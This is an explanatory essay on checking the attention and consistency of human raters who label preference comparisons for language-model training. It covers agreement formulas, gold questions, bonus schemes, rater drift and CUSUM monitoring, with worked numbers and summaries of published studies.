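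The calculation is sound when every question has a right answer that careful people usually find. Preference comparisons often don't have one. If two raters attend to shares t₁ and t₂ of comparisons, the guessing model gives the probability that they agree on a pair as

1/2 + 2 × t₁ × t₂ × (p − 1/2)²

Two fully attentive raters will agree 98% of the time on a pair where 99% of raters prefer the same response, but only 52% of the time on a pair where raters split 60–40. On an even split they will agree half the time, as often as two people choosing at random.

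Because this formula squares p − 1/2, agreement depends even more on easy comparisons than a test with known answers does. On easy pairs, a fully attentive colleague will agree 98% of the time with the rater who guesses on 4% of comparisons and 80% of the time with the one who guesses on 40%, so 20 pairs separate the two raters as well as they would with an answer key. On 60–40 pairs, the agreement rates are 51.9% and 51.2%, and separating the raters equally well would take about 50,000 pairs. Adding more colleagues reduces that number, because the majority's preference on each pair becomes clearer, but the developer has to pay for all their answers.

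In some cases, no amount of voting data can show whether raters disagree because they are guessing or because the pairs are close. In one hypothetical office, all the raters are fully attentive and every pair splits attentive people 80–20. In a second, attentive people would all agree on every pair, but each rater guesses on 40% of them. In both offices, each rater independently picks the favoured response 80% of the time on every pair, so the votes will show the same patterns however many the developer collects, and Dawid and Skene's method will estimate 80% accuracy for everyone. The developer could tell the offices apart with twenty comparisons known to be easy, because the raters in the first would get nearly all of them right.

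The same ambiguity affects real agreement figures. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Fully attentive raters would produce that figure if they split about 84–16 on every pair, and so would raters who would have agreed on every pair but each guessed on a third of them.

### Models that allow for difficulty

Real pairs vary in difficulty, which gives the statistician more evidence about the raters. If four raters agree on many pairs and the fifth repeatedly dissents, the fifth is probably careless. But this evidence comes from pairs on which attentive raters agree, so the developer is still relying on easy comparisons, identified by collecting votes instead of chosen in advance.

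The standard Dawid–Skene model makes poor use of this variation. It gives each rater the same error rates on every item, as the survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. Mandal and colleagues show that this can make the labels less accurate when a dataset mixes easy and hard tasks. They sort the tasks into two groups according to how raters' answers agree, then estimate reliability separately in each group. On most of the real datasets they tried, this gave more accurate labels than skipping the sorting step. But their analysis assumes that every rater answers every task, while a preference dataset typically has a few answers per pair.

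Another successor, MACE, comes closer to the guessing model. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) describes it as a model in which a rater either gives the correct label or "spams", answering without regard to the item. If the spammer flips a coin, this is the guessing model with p set to 1 for every pair. MACE in effect treats all comparisons as easy, so on near-ties it will classify honest differences of taste as spam.

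The model in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) estimates each item's difficulty along with the raters' errors. This is more realistic, but it adds several unknowns per item. With three to five votes per pair, a 3–2 split could mean that the pair is close or that two raters weren't reading, and only the raters' records on clearer pairs can help distinguish between these explanations.

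These models also need an assumption about how often raters are right, because raters who all consistently picked the worse response would agree with each other as often as raters who all picked the better one. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) notes that researchers usually assume raters are right at least half the time, either individually or on average. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of formula but assigns a reliability to each comparison instead of each rater, and has to assume that most comparisons are reliable. These assumptions are reasonable for most raters and most pairs, but least safe where a confident tone or a response's length misleads the majority. A few comparisons with verified answers would test them directly.

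Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The true answer for each pair could be that the first response is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. They calculated a rater's reliability by averaging the rater's chances of giving the right answer in each of these three cases. Mean reliability was 0.646 in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2.

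The method was useful for combining votes. Huang and colleagues trained a Llama model with DPO on MultiPref, using the inferred answers and giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. The model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Gains on other benchmarks and models varied, and a few scores fell slightly.

The reliability scores are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues seem too optimistic when they say that the scores account for difficulty, so that raters who get many ambiguous comparisons aren't unfairly penalised. The method does move many ambiguous pairs into the tie category, which grew from 12% to 29% of MultiPref. But an attentive rater who prefers one response in such a pair then counts as wrong. For the remaining pairs, the model still uses the same accuracy for a rater on close calls as on lopsided ones. A reliability of 0.646 could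 therefore reflect carelessness, honest differences of taste or both.

Some of the scores have simpler problems. The lowest ones in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each answer's position in the list as a stand-in, which means one "rater" may be several people. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), which estimates the reliability of people who compare the emotional content of media, is more cautious and describes its scores as model estimates that depend on the task, not as independent measures of accuracy.

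### Asking the same question twice

Showing a rater the same pair twice is another way to check attention without known answers. An attentive rater may have an unusual preference, but they should still make the same choice the second time. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the probability of getting the same choice both times is 1/2 + t(1 − δ)/2, where δ allows for attentive people who change their minds. If δ is small and most pairs are vague, repeats can reveal more about attention than expert checks do.

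On near-ties, though, δ may be large. The ten people who repeated their comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favoured the same response only 68% of the time. If they were fully attentive throughout, that implies a δ of 0.64. An attentive rater would then repeat 68% of their choices and a coin-flipper 50%, a much narrower gap than the 100% versus 50% on easy pairs.

Repeating a comparison also fails to catch raters who follow a shortcut. Someone who always clicks the response on the left will be consistent unless the developer swaps the order the second time, and someone who always picks the longer response will be consistent even if the order is swapped.

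## Hidden gold questions: choosing them and what they catch

Gold questions are comparisons with known answers. They catch a rater who always clicks on the left, as long as the correct answer is on the left only half the time, so many companies and researchers who collect labels hide a few among the ordinary comparisons and score each rater's answers.

### How the checks run

*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes a typical system. CrowdFlower, a company that passed small jobs to online workers, had them judge whether the products a shop's search engine found matched the search. Workers first took a quiz of 20 search results with known answers, and the company paid only those who passed. Of the 255 people who came to the job, 149 took the quiz and 116 passed. After that, every 20 new results came with five more whose answers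 were known. Workers who got one of these wrong saw the right answer and the reason for it. The system warned and then blocked workers whose accuracy fell too low.

Potato is a current program for collecting labels, and its guide, *Quality Control Features*, describes a similar routine. In the guide's example settings, the program inserts a gold question every 20 items and flags anyone who scores below 70% after ten of them. It can also insert separate attention checks, with a warning after two failures and a block after five, and can count any answer given in under three seconds as a failure. Unlike CrowdFlower's system, it doesn't tell raters how they did on gold questions by default.

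If one question in 20 is a gold question, a rater will have labelled about 200 items before the program has ten gold answers to judge them by. At a dollar per item, the developer may have spent $200 on someone who clicks at random. An entry quiz reduces that risk, but it shows only how people work when they know they are taking a test.

A pass mark of 70% is too low for easy comparisons, because raters choosing between two responses can guess on 60% of them, answer the rest correctly, and still average 70%. *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, used the same mark, with 100 gold texts in every round of labelling. A score of 70% is demanding when raters choose among many labels, since most guesses are wrong.

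The table shows how often three kinds of rater would pass under different rules. The careful rater guesses on 4% of comparisons and the careless one on 40%, as in the earlier example. Attentive raters always get the gold questions right.

| Right answers needed | Careful rater passes | Careless rater passes | Coin-flipper passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 96% | 64% | 25% |
| 7 of 10 | over 99% | 88% | 17% |
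| 18 of 20 | 99% | 21% | 0.02% |
| 20 of 20 | 67% | 1% | almost never |

The 70% rule lets through most careless raters and one in six of those who guess at random. Requiring a perfect score on 20 questions removes nearly all of both groups, but also a third of the careful raters. Allowing one or two mistakes in 20 is a much better compromise.

It is hard to say which rules people use. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that 9% of published works with manual labelling used control questions and 18% used a qualification test. Others may have used them without mentioning it. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) examined 171 papers about experiments on online workers. Of the papers where researchers had used gold questions, only 29.2% explicitly described the set-up, such as how often the questions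 appeared and what score a worker needed.

For preference data, companies seem to rely more on experts. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues describe expert inspection as the industry's main method, although it needs hundreds of answers per rater when most preferences are vague. OpenAI screened the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT before hiring them. But the group it hired without a screening test agreed with each other slightly more often, so there is no sign that screening made raters more consistent.

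### Checks that give away the answer

Survey researchers often use a simpler device, the instructed check, which tells people which answer to give. It takes almost no effort to write, and nobody has to establish the right answer. But it looks like a check, so people can learn to spot it. CloudResearch, a company that provides online research services, warns that some participants have seen the common attention checks so often that they pass even when their other answers are poor. It adds that some checks are useless because the people who pass and the people who fail give similar answers to everything else.

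Careful raters can also fail instructed checks. In one experiment, raters had to choose the safer of two responses. One prompt asked how to use social media to make an ex feel bad, and an added sentence told raters to select Response 2 to get a bonus. Response 1 called the idea nasty and suggested talking to friends or a therapist. Response 2 recommended posting negative comments about the ex and sharing old memories of the couple. A rater who concentrated on the responses and followed the main instructions would have picked Response 1 and failed the check.

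Liu and colleagues argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good gold question needs both a near-certain answer and the same format as the ordinary comparisons. If the format is different, raters can recognize the checks and save their attention for them, and their gold scores will overstate the quality of the rest of their work.

To test how much format matters, Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person compared nine pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, including two checks. Half of the participants saw real gold questions, which the researchers had chosen with reward models. The model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gave the expected answers a probability above 0.9999. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. All participants knew that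 the job included an attention check similar to the other questions and that passing it would earn them a bonus worth half of their base pay.

The researchers then compared how well people who passed and people who failed did on the seven ordinary pairs:

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
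| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Real gold questions separated good raters from poor ones better, but the evidence is weak. The gaps differ by 4.1 points, which is less than a third of one answer, since each person judged seven ordinary pairs. Liu and colleagues don't report a significance test. If each group of 45 had split evenly between passing and failing, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the gaps by about five points, and by more if the split were uneven. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the two kinds of check are equally good.

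An 11-point gap is about what the guessing model predicts. If half the participants had rated like the careful rater in the table and half like the careless one, those who passed would have scored 91% on easy pairs and those who failed 82%. Other mixtures would also fit, but in this one 40% of the people who passed would be careless raters, because two questions are far too few to catch most of them. A developer could expect better work on average from the people who passed, but couldn't be sure that any one of them was careful.

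The seven ordinary pairs were also fairly easy. The researchers wanted reliable answers to score against, so they kept only pairs on which a reward model gave the dataset's preferred response a probability above 90%. The results therefore don't show whether people who pass gold questions are better at judging near-ties. Liu and colleagues also suggest that real gold questions influence raters' behaviour more than instructed checks do. The experiment can't establish this, because the checks may just have sorted people who would have worked the same way without them.

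### Raters who aim for the pass mark

Most of the paper by Liu and colleagues is about the bonus. In their model, a company pays each rater a base wage, plus a fixed bonus if the rater's answers to the gold questions pass a test. Careful work takes effort, which the company can't observe directly. The rater knows the bonus rule and chooses how much care to take.

Longer tests would quickly become very accurate if raters always worked with the same care, because the chance that bad luck fails someone clearly above the pass mark shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. But raters who know this can work less carefully.

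Suppose the pass mark is 85%, and a rater who gets 98% of gold questions right considers guessing on a fifth of the comparisons, which would lower that figure to 90%. Guessing would reduce the rater's chance of a bonus from 98% to 74% on a ten-question test, where passing takes nine right answers, but only from nearly 100% to 96% on a 100-question test. The longer test therefore deters guessing much less, as long as the rater's accuracy stays above the pass mark.

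As tests get longer, raters can therefore move closer to the pass mark. The company can respond by raising the mark towards the level of care it wants. Then even raters who work at that level are near the mark, and luck has more influence on whether they pass. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the best bonus rule that still makes raters choose the desired level of care, the variance of the test result shrinks only in proportion to

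1 / √(n log n)

where n is the number of gold questions. An increase from 25 questions to 100 divides the variance by about 2.4. If 25 questions leave a 10% chance that a rater working at the desired level misses the bonus, 100 questions would leave about 4%. With the exponential rate, the figure would be around 0.01%. These numbers only illustrate the two rates, because the theorem doesn't fix the constants.

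The theorem assumes that raters know the rule and can adjust their care precisely. Few people know their own error rate that well, and a developer can make the adjustment harder by keeping gold scores and the pass mark secret. But raters who stay on a job for months and are granted or refused a bonus every week may work out roughly how little care is enough to earn it.

Paying in proportion to the gold score avoids the problem of a fixed mark, because every improvement raises the rater's pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu and colleagues) compares each payment scheme with an ideal one in which the company knows exactly how careful a rater is. With a two-level bonus, the company's shortfall shrinks at the slow rate above. With proportional pay, it shrinks as 1/n, so four times as many questions cut it to a quarter, and no other contract can do fundamentally better. The shortfall is also smaller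 when each question reveals more about the rater's care, which is another reason to use easy comparisons. The company should pay only for the part of the score above 50%, since a rater who guesses at random will get about half of the gold questions right.

### Gold questions that teach a bias

Gold questions can change how people answer the ordinary comparisons. CrowdFlower noticed that honest workers picked up which answers were common among the gold questions and applied that pattern to the rest of the job. Le and colleagues tested this by running the search job five times, each with different workers and a different mix of gold answers. The workers sorted results into four categories, and about 83% of the results to be judged belonged in "Not Matching".

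Someone who answered "Not Matching" to every real question would have been right 82.67% of the time. Individual workers were right 79% of the time when 84% of the gold answers were "Not Matching", which was the best of the five results. The majority vote of several workers was most accurate, at 87.67%, when the gold answers were split most evenly, with 47% "Not Matching". It was right 85% of the time when the gold answers had the same mix as the real ones.

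A likely explanation is that leaning towards the common answer helps a worker who is unsure, but leads many workers to misjudge the same unusual results, which a majority vote can't correct. Just 25 workers passed the quiz in the most even group and 17 in the group with the realistic mix, so the difference of less than three points is only suggestive.

In preference data, a feature that the better responses share is the equivalent of a common category. In both of the real gold questions that Liu and colleagues used, the right answer discouraged the user from doing something harmful. Raters are unlikely to learn much from two such questions, but if they got feedback on dozens, they might start to prefer whichever response is more reluctant, even when the request is harmless. A reward model trained on their answers could learn the same preference.

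The remedy is to vary the gold questions so that no shortcut solves them. The correct response should come first about as often as second, be the longer one about as often as the shorter, and be a refusal about as often as a direct answer. The developer can check this by calculating how many gold questions a simple rule, such as "always pick the longer one", would get right. If any such rule gets much more than half right, the questions are not varied enough.

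Silent checks are another safeguard, because raters can't learn much from questions if they never see the answers. But feedback can help honest people who have misunderstood the instructions, and Le and colleagues expected many workers to read the instructions only after making a mistake. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) mentions training that continues until a worker reaches a set standard, and warns that the choice of examples can bias the results. A reasonable compromise is to give feedback on a balanced set of examples during the entry quiz and keep the later checks silent.

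### Keeping the questions unfamiliar

Raters who see the same gold questions repeatedly can learn to recognise them and then answer the rest at random. Dai and Brydon's 2012 patent application for Google, *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, lists this as a drawback of gold questions, along with the cost of having experts write the answers.

Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred gold questions. That may be enough for a short project, but a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week, with one gold question in every 20, will see 50 gold questions a week. A set of 100 would start repeating after two weeks. If raters don't share answers, the developer can show everyone the same new questions, so 50 new ones a week would be enough for any number of raters.

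Potato can supply new gold questions automatically. In the example settings, an ordinary item becomes a gold question once three people have answered it and all agree. The program then scores later raters on that item when it comes up in their normal work. It doesn't score the people whose answers created the gold question, and it ignores labels from AI systems because they may all make the same mistake. This method is cheap, and the new gold questions look like the other items because they were drawn from them.

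But three matching answers are weak evidence that a comparison is easy. In the earlier example, where half of the pool was easy pairs and half coin flips, about one in five unanimous pairs was a coin flip. Fully attentive raters would match only about 89% of gold questions chosen this way, and a pass mark of 90% would fail more than half of them on a long test. If the program required five matching answers, they would match about 96%. Developers can also check the gold questions that good raters miss most often and remove any that turn out to be close.

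Gold questions can work for preference data even though, as Dai and Brydon mention, many tasks may seem too subjective for them. Most comparisons between two good answers have no agreed winner, but the same dataset will usually contain some comparisons that nearly everyone answers the same way, and those are enough to test annotators' attention.

### Attention without skill

A high score on easy gold questions shows that a rater was reading, but not that they can check a fact, follow a proof or apply a long set of guidelines. A rater who spots an out-of-place paragraph about Italian cooking might still miss a false claim in a confident answer, as crowdworkers often did in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*.

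Developers who need these skills can add harder gold questions with answers that experts have verified. For example, both responses could explain a tax rule clearly, while one gives the wrong deadline. Developers should score these questions separately from the easy ones and base the pass mark on how well trusted raters do, since even they will miss some. With a combined score, developers couldn't tell a careful rater who lacks the knowledge and might need training from a knowledgeable one who isn't reading and might need a warning.

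Testing raters' skill takes more questions than testing whether they are careful. Suppose skilled raters get 80% of the harder questions right and other attentive raters get 60%. A developer would need about 55 harder questions to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction, compared with about 30 easy ones to separate the careful and careless raters from the table equally well. Harder questions also take more work to prepare, because someone has to check every answer.

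### Answers written by AI

An AI system posing as a human respondent can pass a survey's quality checks, according to a 2025 paper by the political scientist Sean Westwood (summarised in DC Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025). A high score on gold questions is therefore no longer good evidence that a person did the work.

Researchers disagree about how common this is. A later study funded by Prolific, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and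 colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, replied that Westwood and others had overstated the threat.

The flagged responses in the Prolific study were mostly of poor quality, and one of the researchers attributed them to old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Gold questions should catch such scripts easily. They should also catch some of the people described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, who fill in English surveys for money although they speak little or no English. But when the Prolific researchers gave their survey to modern chatbots, the chatbots beat people on nearly all quality measures. These figures come from surveys, and the share of AI answers in paid preference labelling could be higher or lower. Gold questions won't reveal when a developer pays a dollar for a human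 judgement and receives an AI model's, which costs less than a cent.

A wrong answer to an easy gold question is much more informative than a right one. The careless rater from the table is ten times as likely as the careful one to get such a question wrong, while the careful rater is only 1.2 times as likely to get it right, so it takes about 11 right answers to offset one wrong one. Several misses in a short period are a good reason to review a rater's other work or stop using it. A long run of right answers makes frequent guessing unlikely, but it doesn't distinguish between a skilled person, an attentive person who can't judge the hard cases, and an AI model.

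## Detecting change in raters over time

Rater drift is a change over time in how carefully, or by what standard, a rater judges. For example, a rater who passes every gold question in March may be guessing by June. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists rater drift among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Easy comparisons can reveal some drift, but the developer has to look at when the mistakes happen as well as the total score.

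### Tired, careless or replaced

Raters can tire within a session, put in less effort as the weeks go by, or begin to judge by a different standard. The average across raters can also change when new raters replace old ones, even if no individual rater changes.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for signs of fatigue in the records of 2,571 crowdworkers who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat and truck. Eighteen workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first hundred photographs to the second. Other people stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder images don't explain the drops. If all 2,571 workers had a steady accuracy of 95%, only one or two would show a drop that large by chance.

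Drops this large were rare, but nine of the 18 workers who had one still passed the attention checks. One of those nine got only about 15% right over a stretch of around 20 photographs, then recovered and finished with nine of ten checks correct. A session of 200 photographs contains ten checks, so a lapse of that length will include about one check and hardly change the total score.

Experts also tire. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

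The evidence on effort over longer periods is mixed. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed workers on Mechanical Turk for three to nine months. Among people who did at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions about them. People who checked other workers' questions agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end. A worker's first five tasks predicted their accuracy near the end to within 3.4 points on average, so Hata and colleagues suggest using fewer gold questions for people who have proved reliable.

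They also ran an experiment with 1,134 workers that bears on the theory that raters aim for the pass mark. Workers didn't adjust their quality to the standard they had to meet. Those above it carried on as before, and many of those below it left. This is some reassurance for developers who use a fixed pass mark, although the workers were trying to avoid rejection rather than earn a weekly bonus.

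In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) paid people to draw a box around every face in photographs that contained between one and 14 faces. Quality did fall as people completed more tasks if they had no gold questions, or had them only at the start. It held steady if gold questions appeared throughout.

These gold questions were visible, meaning workers saw their mistakes right after answering. The feedback may have kept people careful, and the checks also led many to leave early. The experiment is therefore better evidence that regular gold questions prevent a decline than that they detect one. It was also small, with 24 workers in the group without gold questions. But drawing 14 boxes for a fixed fee gives people a reason to cut corners, and so does reading two long responses to the end. A developer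 shouldn't assume that its raters will stay as steady as the workers Hata and colleagues studied.

Turnover among raters can look like drift. Only about 10% of the workers in the study by Hata and colleagues were still active in its final week. Suppose a team gets 98% of gold questions right, and the developer replaces 40% of its members with newcomers who get 90% right. The team's average falls to 94.8%, although nobody has become less careful. The developer can avoid this mistake by comparing each rater with their own earlier record.

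### How exam boards monitor markers

Exam boards in England face the same problem when examiners mark scripts for weeks. *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, an official guide, describes the usual method for on-screen marking, called seeding. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some student responses and agree a mark for each. The exam board then mixes these "seeds" at random into the examiners' work without telling them. An examiner who gives a seed a mark very different from the agreed one may have to stop and retrain. According to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), the examiner's mark for a seed has no effect on the student's result.

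Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018), a blog post from the exam regulator, mentions two features that would suit preference data. In some systems, examiners must mark seeds acceptably every time they log on, which limits the damage from a bad day. An examiner who fails a later seed must stop marking that question but can mark others while a team leader reviews the work. Similarly, a rater who starts to miss gold questions about code could keep working on other prompts.

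*Marking consistency metrics an update* found that consistency at national level neither improved nor deteriorated between 2013 and 2017. However, a national average can stay level while individual markers drift in opposite directions.

Seeds, the hidden checks used in exam marking, can include responses that need careful judgement because senior examiners have the authority to set the mark, even where another mark would also be reasonable. Usually nobody has that authority over a near-tie between two AI responses. A developer can therefore use the same kind of hidden check, but the answer key will be reliable only for comparisons with a clear winner.

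### Harder pairs or worse raters?

When a language model is weak, one of the two responses in a comparison will often contain an obvious mistake. As the model improves, both responses are more likely to be good, so raters should disagree more often even if they work the same way as before. OpenAI's researchers, for example, agreed with each other less often on the hardest pairs of summaries than on the easiest.

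A developer can detect changes in raters by hiding easy comparisons from a fixed set among the ordinary ones. Suppose the agreement rate between raters falls from 75% to 68% over six months. This drop alone doesn't show whether the pairs or the raters have changed. If raters get 97% of the easy comparisons right, as before, the pairs have probably become harder. If their accuracy on the easy comparisons has dropped to 90%, the raters have changed.

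The guessing model can also show whether the change in raters is large enough to explain the fall. If attentive raters always get the easy comparisons right, 97% accuracy means guessing on 6% of comparisons, and 90% means guessing on 20%. For two raters who each attend to a share t of comparisons, the agreement rate is

1/2 + 2 × t² × (p − 1/2)²

At the start, t is 0.94 and agreement is 75%, so (p − 1/2)² must average about 0.141, as it would if every pair split attentive raters 88–12. If the pairs stay the same and t falls to 0.80, agreement falls to 1/2 + 2 × 0.64 × 0.141, or 68%, so more guessing can account for the whole drop.

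| | At the start | Harder pairs | Worse raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 75% | 68% | 68% |
| Accuracy on fixed easy comparisons | 97% | 97% | 90% |
| Guessing rate | 6% | 6% | 20% |
| Typical split among attentive raters | 88–12 | 82–18 | 88–12 |

Both changes can happen together. If accuracy on the easy comparisons fell to 94%, the formula would predict agreement of 72%. The raters would then account for about three points of the seven-point fall, and harder pairs for the rest.

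This test needs few answers. If accuracy drops from 97% to 90%, 200 easy answers from each period give a typical error of about 2.4 percentage points in the measured change. The developer could instead give old ordinary pairs to the current raters and check whether agreement is still 75%. For similar certainty, that would take about 700 pairs per period with two answers each, or seven times as many answers.

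Having raters label old pairs again costs more, but it is sometimes worth the money because raters who have started to skim can still score 97% on easy comparisons. If agreement has fallen on the old pairs as well as on new ones, the raters have changed in a way that the easy comparisons missed.

The fixed set also has to stay unfamiliar to raters. The developer can verify a large bank of easy comparisons at the start and show raters a different random sample each month, so that the samples are equally hard on average but nobody sees the same pair twice. If the bank contains clumsy responses from an early model, though, they will stand out once everything else comes from a much better one. The developer can reduce this problem by making new pairs with deliberately damaged responses from the current model, then testing them alongside the old pairs before switching.

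### A running test for one rater

A monthly average may be too slow to show that a rater has become careless. But if a developer checks the average after every answer, bad luck will eventually make a careful rater look careless. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a running test that deals with both problems. Factories have used it since the 1950s to detect when a machine starts producing more faulty parts.

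Suppose a careful rater gets 2% of gold questions wrong, and the developer wants to know quickly if this rises to 10%. In the guessing model, that means an increase in guessing from 4% of comparisons to 20%. The test works like this:

1. Start the rater's total at zero.
2. After a wrong answer, add log(0.10/0.02), which is 1.61. A wrong answer is five times as likely at the higher error rate.
3. After a right answer, add log(0.90/0.98), which is −0.085. A right answer is only slightly less likely at the higher error rate.
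4. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

One wrong answer counts as much as about 19 right ones, so the developer can add 19 points for a wrong answer and subtract one for a right answer. A threshold of 58 points works well. Suppose a rater misses a gold question, gets nine right, misses one, gets five right, misses one, gets three right and misses another. The total runs 19, 10, 29, 24, 43, 40, 59, and the last miss raises the alarm. Any four misses within 22 gold questions will raise it.

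The reset in step 4 keeps a rater's earlier good work from hiding later bad work. Without it, a rater with 500 right answers could guess for weeks before the new errors offset them in the total.

The table gives the average wait for an alarm when the total starts at zero. It assumes the rater answers 200 comparisons a day, five days a week, and that either one in 20 or one in five of those is a gold question.

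| Error rate on gold questions | Gold answers before an alarm | Working days, one in 20 | Working days, one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 4,500 | 450 | 112 |
| 5% | 221 | 22 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 54 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 50% (random clicking) | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If one question in 20 is a gold question, the developer will notice the rise to 10% after about a week, when the rater has answered about 1,080 comparisons and guessed on about 216 of them. If one in five is a gold question, the developer will notice after only 270 comparisons, 54 of them guesses, but will spend a fifth of the labelling budget on gold questions.

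In the best-performing version of their experiment, Hettiachchi and colleagues used a cheaper schedule, with many gold questions at first and then only one for every 19 ordinary tasks. Workers who failed one got another immediately, until they passed or had failed three in a row with a low average. A developer using CUSUM could likewise increase the share of gold questions for a rater whose total has risen after two misses close together.

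The test also catches raters who reverse the scale. Some interfaces run from "first response much better" to "second response much better", and a rater may confuse the two ends after a redesign. That rater will get nearly every gold question wrong, so the test will flag them after about four gold questions, which takes less than half a day if one comparison in 20 is a gold question. A short message may be enough to correct an attentive rater, but until then their answers are worse than random.

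Even a careful rater will trigger a false alarm about every 90 weeks if one question in 20 is a gold question, so a team of 200 careful raters will trigger about two a week. An alarm should therefore lead to a review of recent work, not automatic dismissal of the rater. Lowering the threshold to 39 points would cut the average wait for an alarm at a 10% error rate from 54 gold answers to 36, but the same team would then trigger about 11 false alarms a week.

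CUSUM is less useful for detecting fatigue within a day, because ten gold answers from one rater are too few to compare the morning with the afternoon. But 200 raters together give the developer 2,000 gold answers a day. A week of these, sorted by hour, would be enough to show the team's error rate doubling from 2% to 4% by the end of the day. A shorter shift or an extra break may then help more than warning individual raters.

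### Asking again

Another check is to ask the same question twice, and some researchers combine this with gold questions in one session. In *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment*, Ying, Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2022) had people rate 90 clips from video calls. They placed five clips with known scores in the first half and five repeated clips in the second, and removed people whose ratings were unreliable.

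In *QAScore*, Ji, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rate computer-generated questions about a passage. Each job contained 11 ordinary questions, exact repeats of three of them, and damaged copies of six, in which random words had replaced part of the text. To pass, a worker had to rate the damaged copies significantly lower than the originals, and only 123 of 356 did. The repeats did not count toward passing, which makes sense if the aim is to find out who is reading.

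Damaged copies are better than repeated comparisons for detecting a change in a rater. If a rater's guessing rises from 4% to 20% of comparisons, accuracy on easy comparisons falls by eight points. Consistency on repeated comparisons falls by only about three points, if attentive raters make the same choice 68% of the time, as the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. Repeats are more useful for finding out whether a rater has a stable opinion.

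Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often score the same response inconsistently. In the PRISM dataset, where people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, one person rated the same exchange three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The user had written "Hello" and the chatbot had replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" This was one of 44 cases in which someone gave an identical response from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers selected those cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

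Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a prompt is. They report that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They called a rater inconsistent if the rater's scores for prompts on one theme, such as privacy, varied a lot compared with random selections of that rater's scores. This measure doesn't use repeated questions, so someone who finds one privacy prompt harmless and another dangerous could count as inconsistent without contradicting themselves.

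In a simulation described in an appendix, five raters at a time voted on each prompt. The majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half of raters, but it also changed for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. Some of the changes may come from using different people rather than from removing unreliable ones. The two halves do still differ, since the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

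Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that these raters were not paying attention by saying that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items. They give no figures for this, but it is plausible, because a careful reader may have no fixed view of how many points a greeting deserves.

All these results concern scores, not choices between two responses. With nothing to compare the greeting to, a person has to invent a scale and may invent a different one next time. But the same person would probably choose the greeting over a paragraph of nonsense every time. Comparisons remove some of this instability, but the 68% figure suggests that plenty remains when both responses are good.

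Repeating a few items adds little to the rating work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't just remember their first answer. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but too few to measure a small change.

### When tastes change

Easy comparisons can detect when a rater stops reading or reverses the scale, because that rater will soon choose responses that nearly everyone else rejects. They can't detect a change in taste, however many the developer buys. If a user asks about a drooping basil plant, a rater who used to like detailed answers and now likes short ones will still prefer advice about the plant to a paragraph about Italian cooking.

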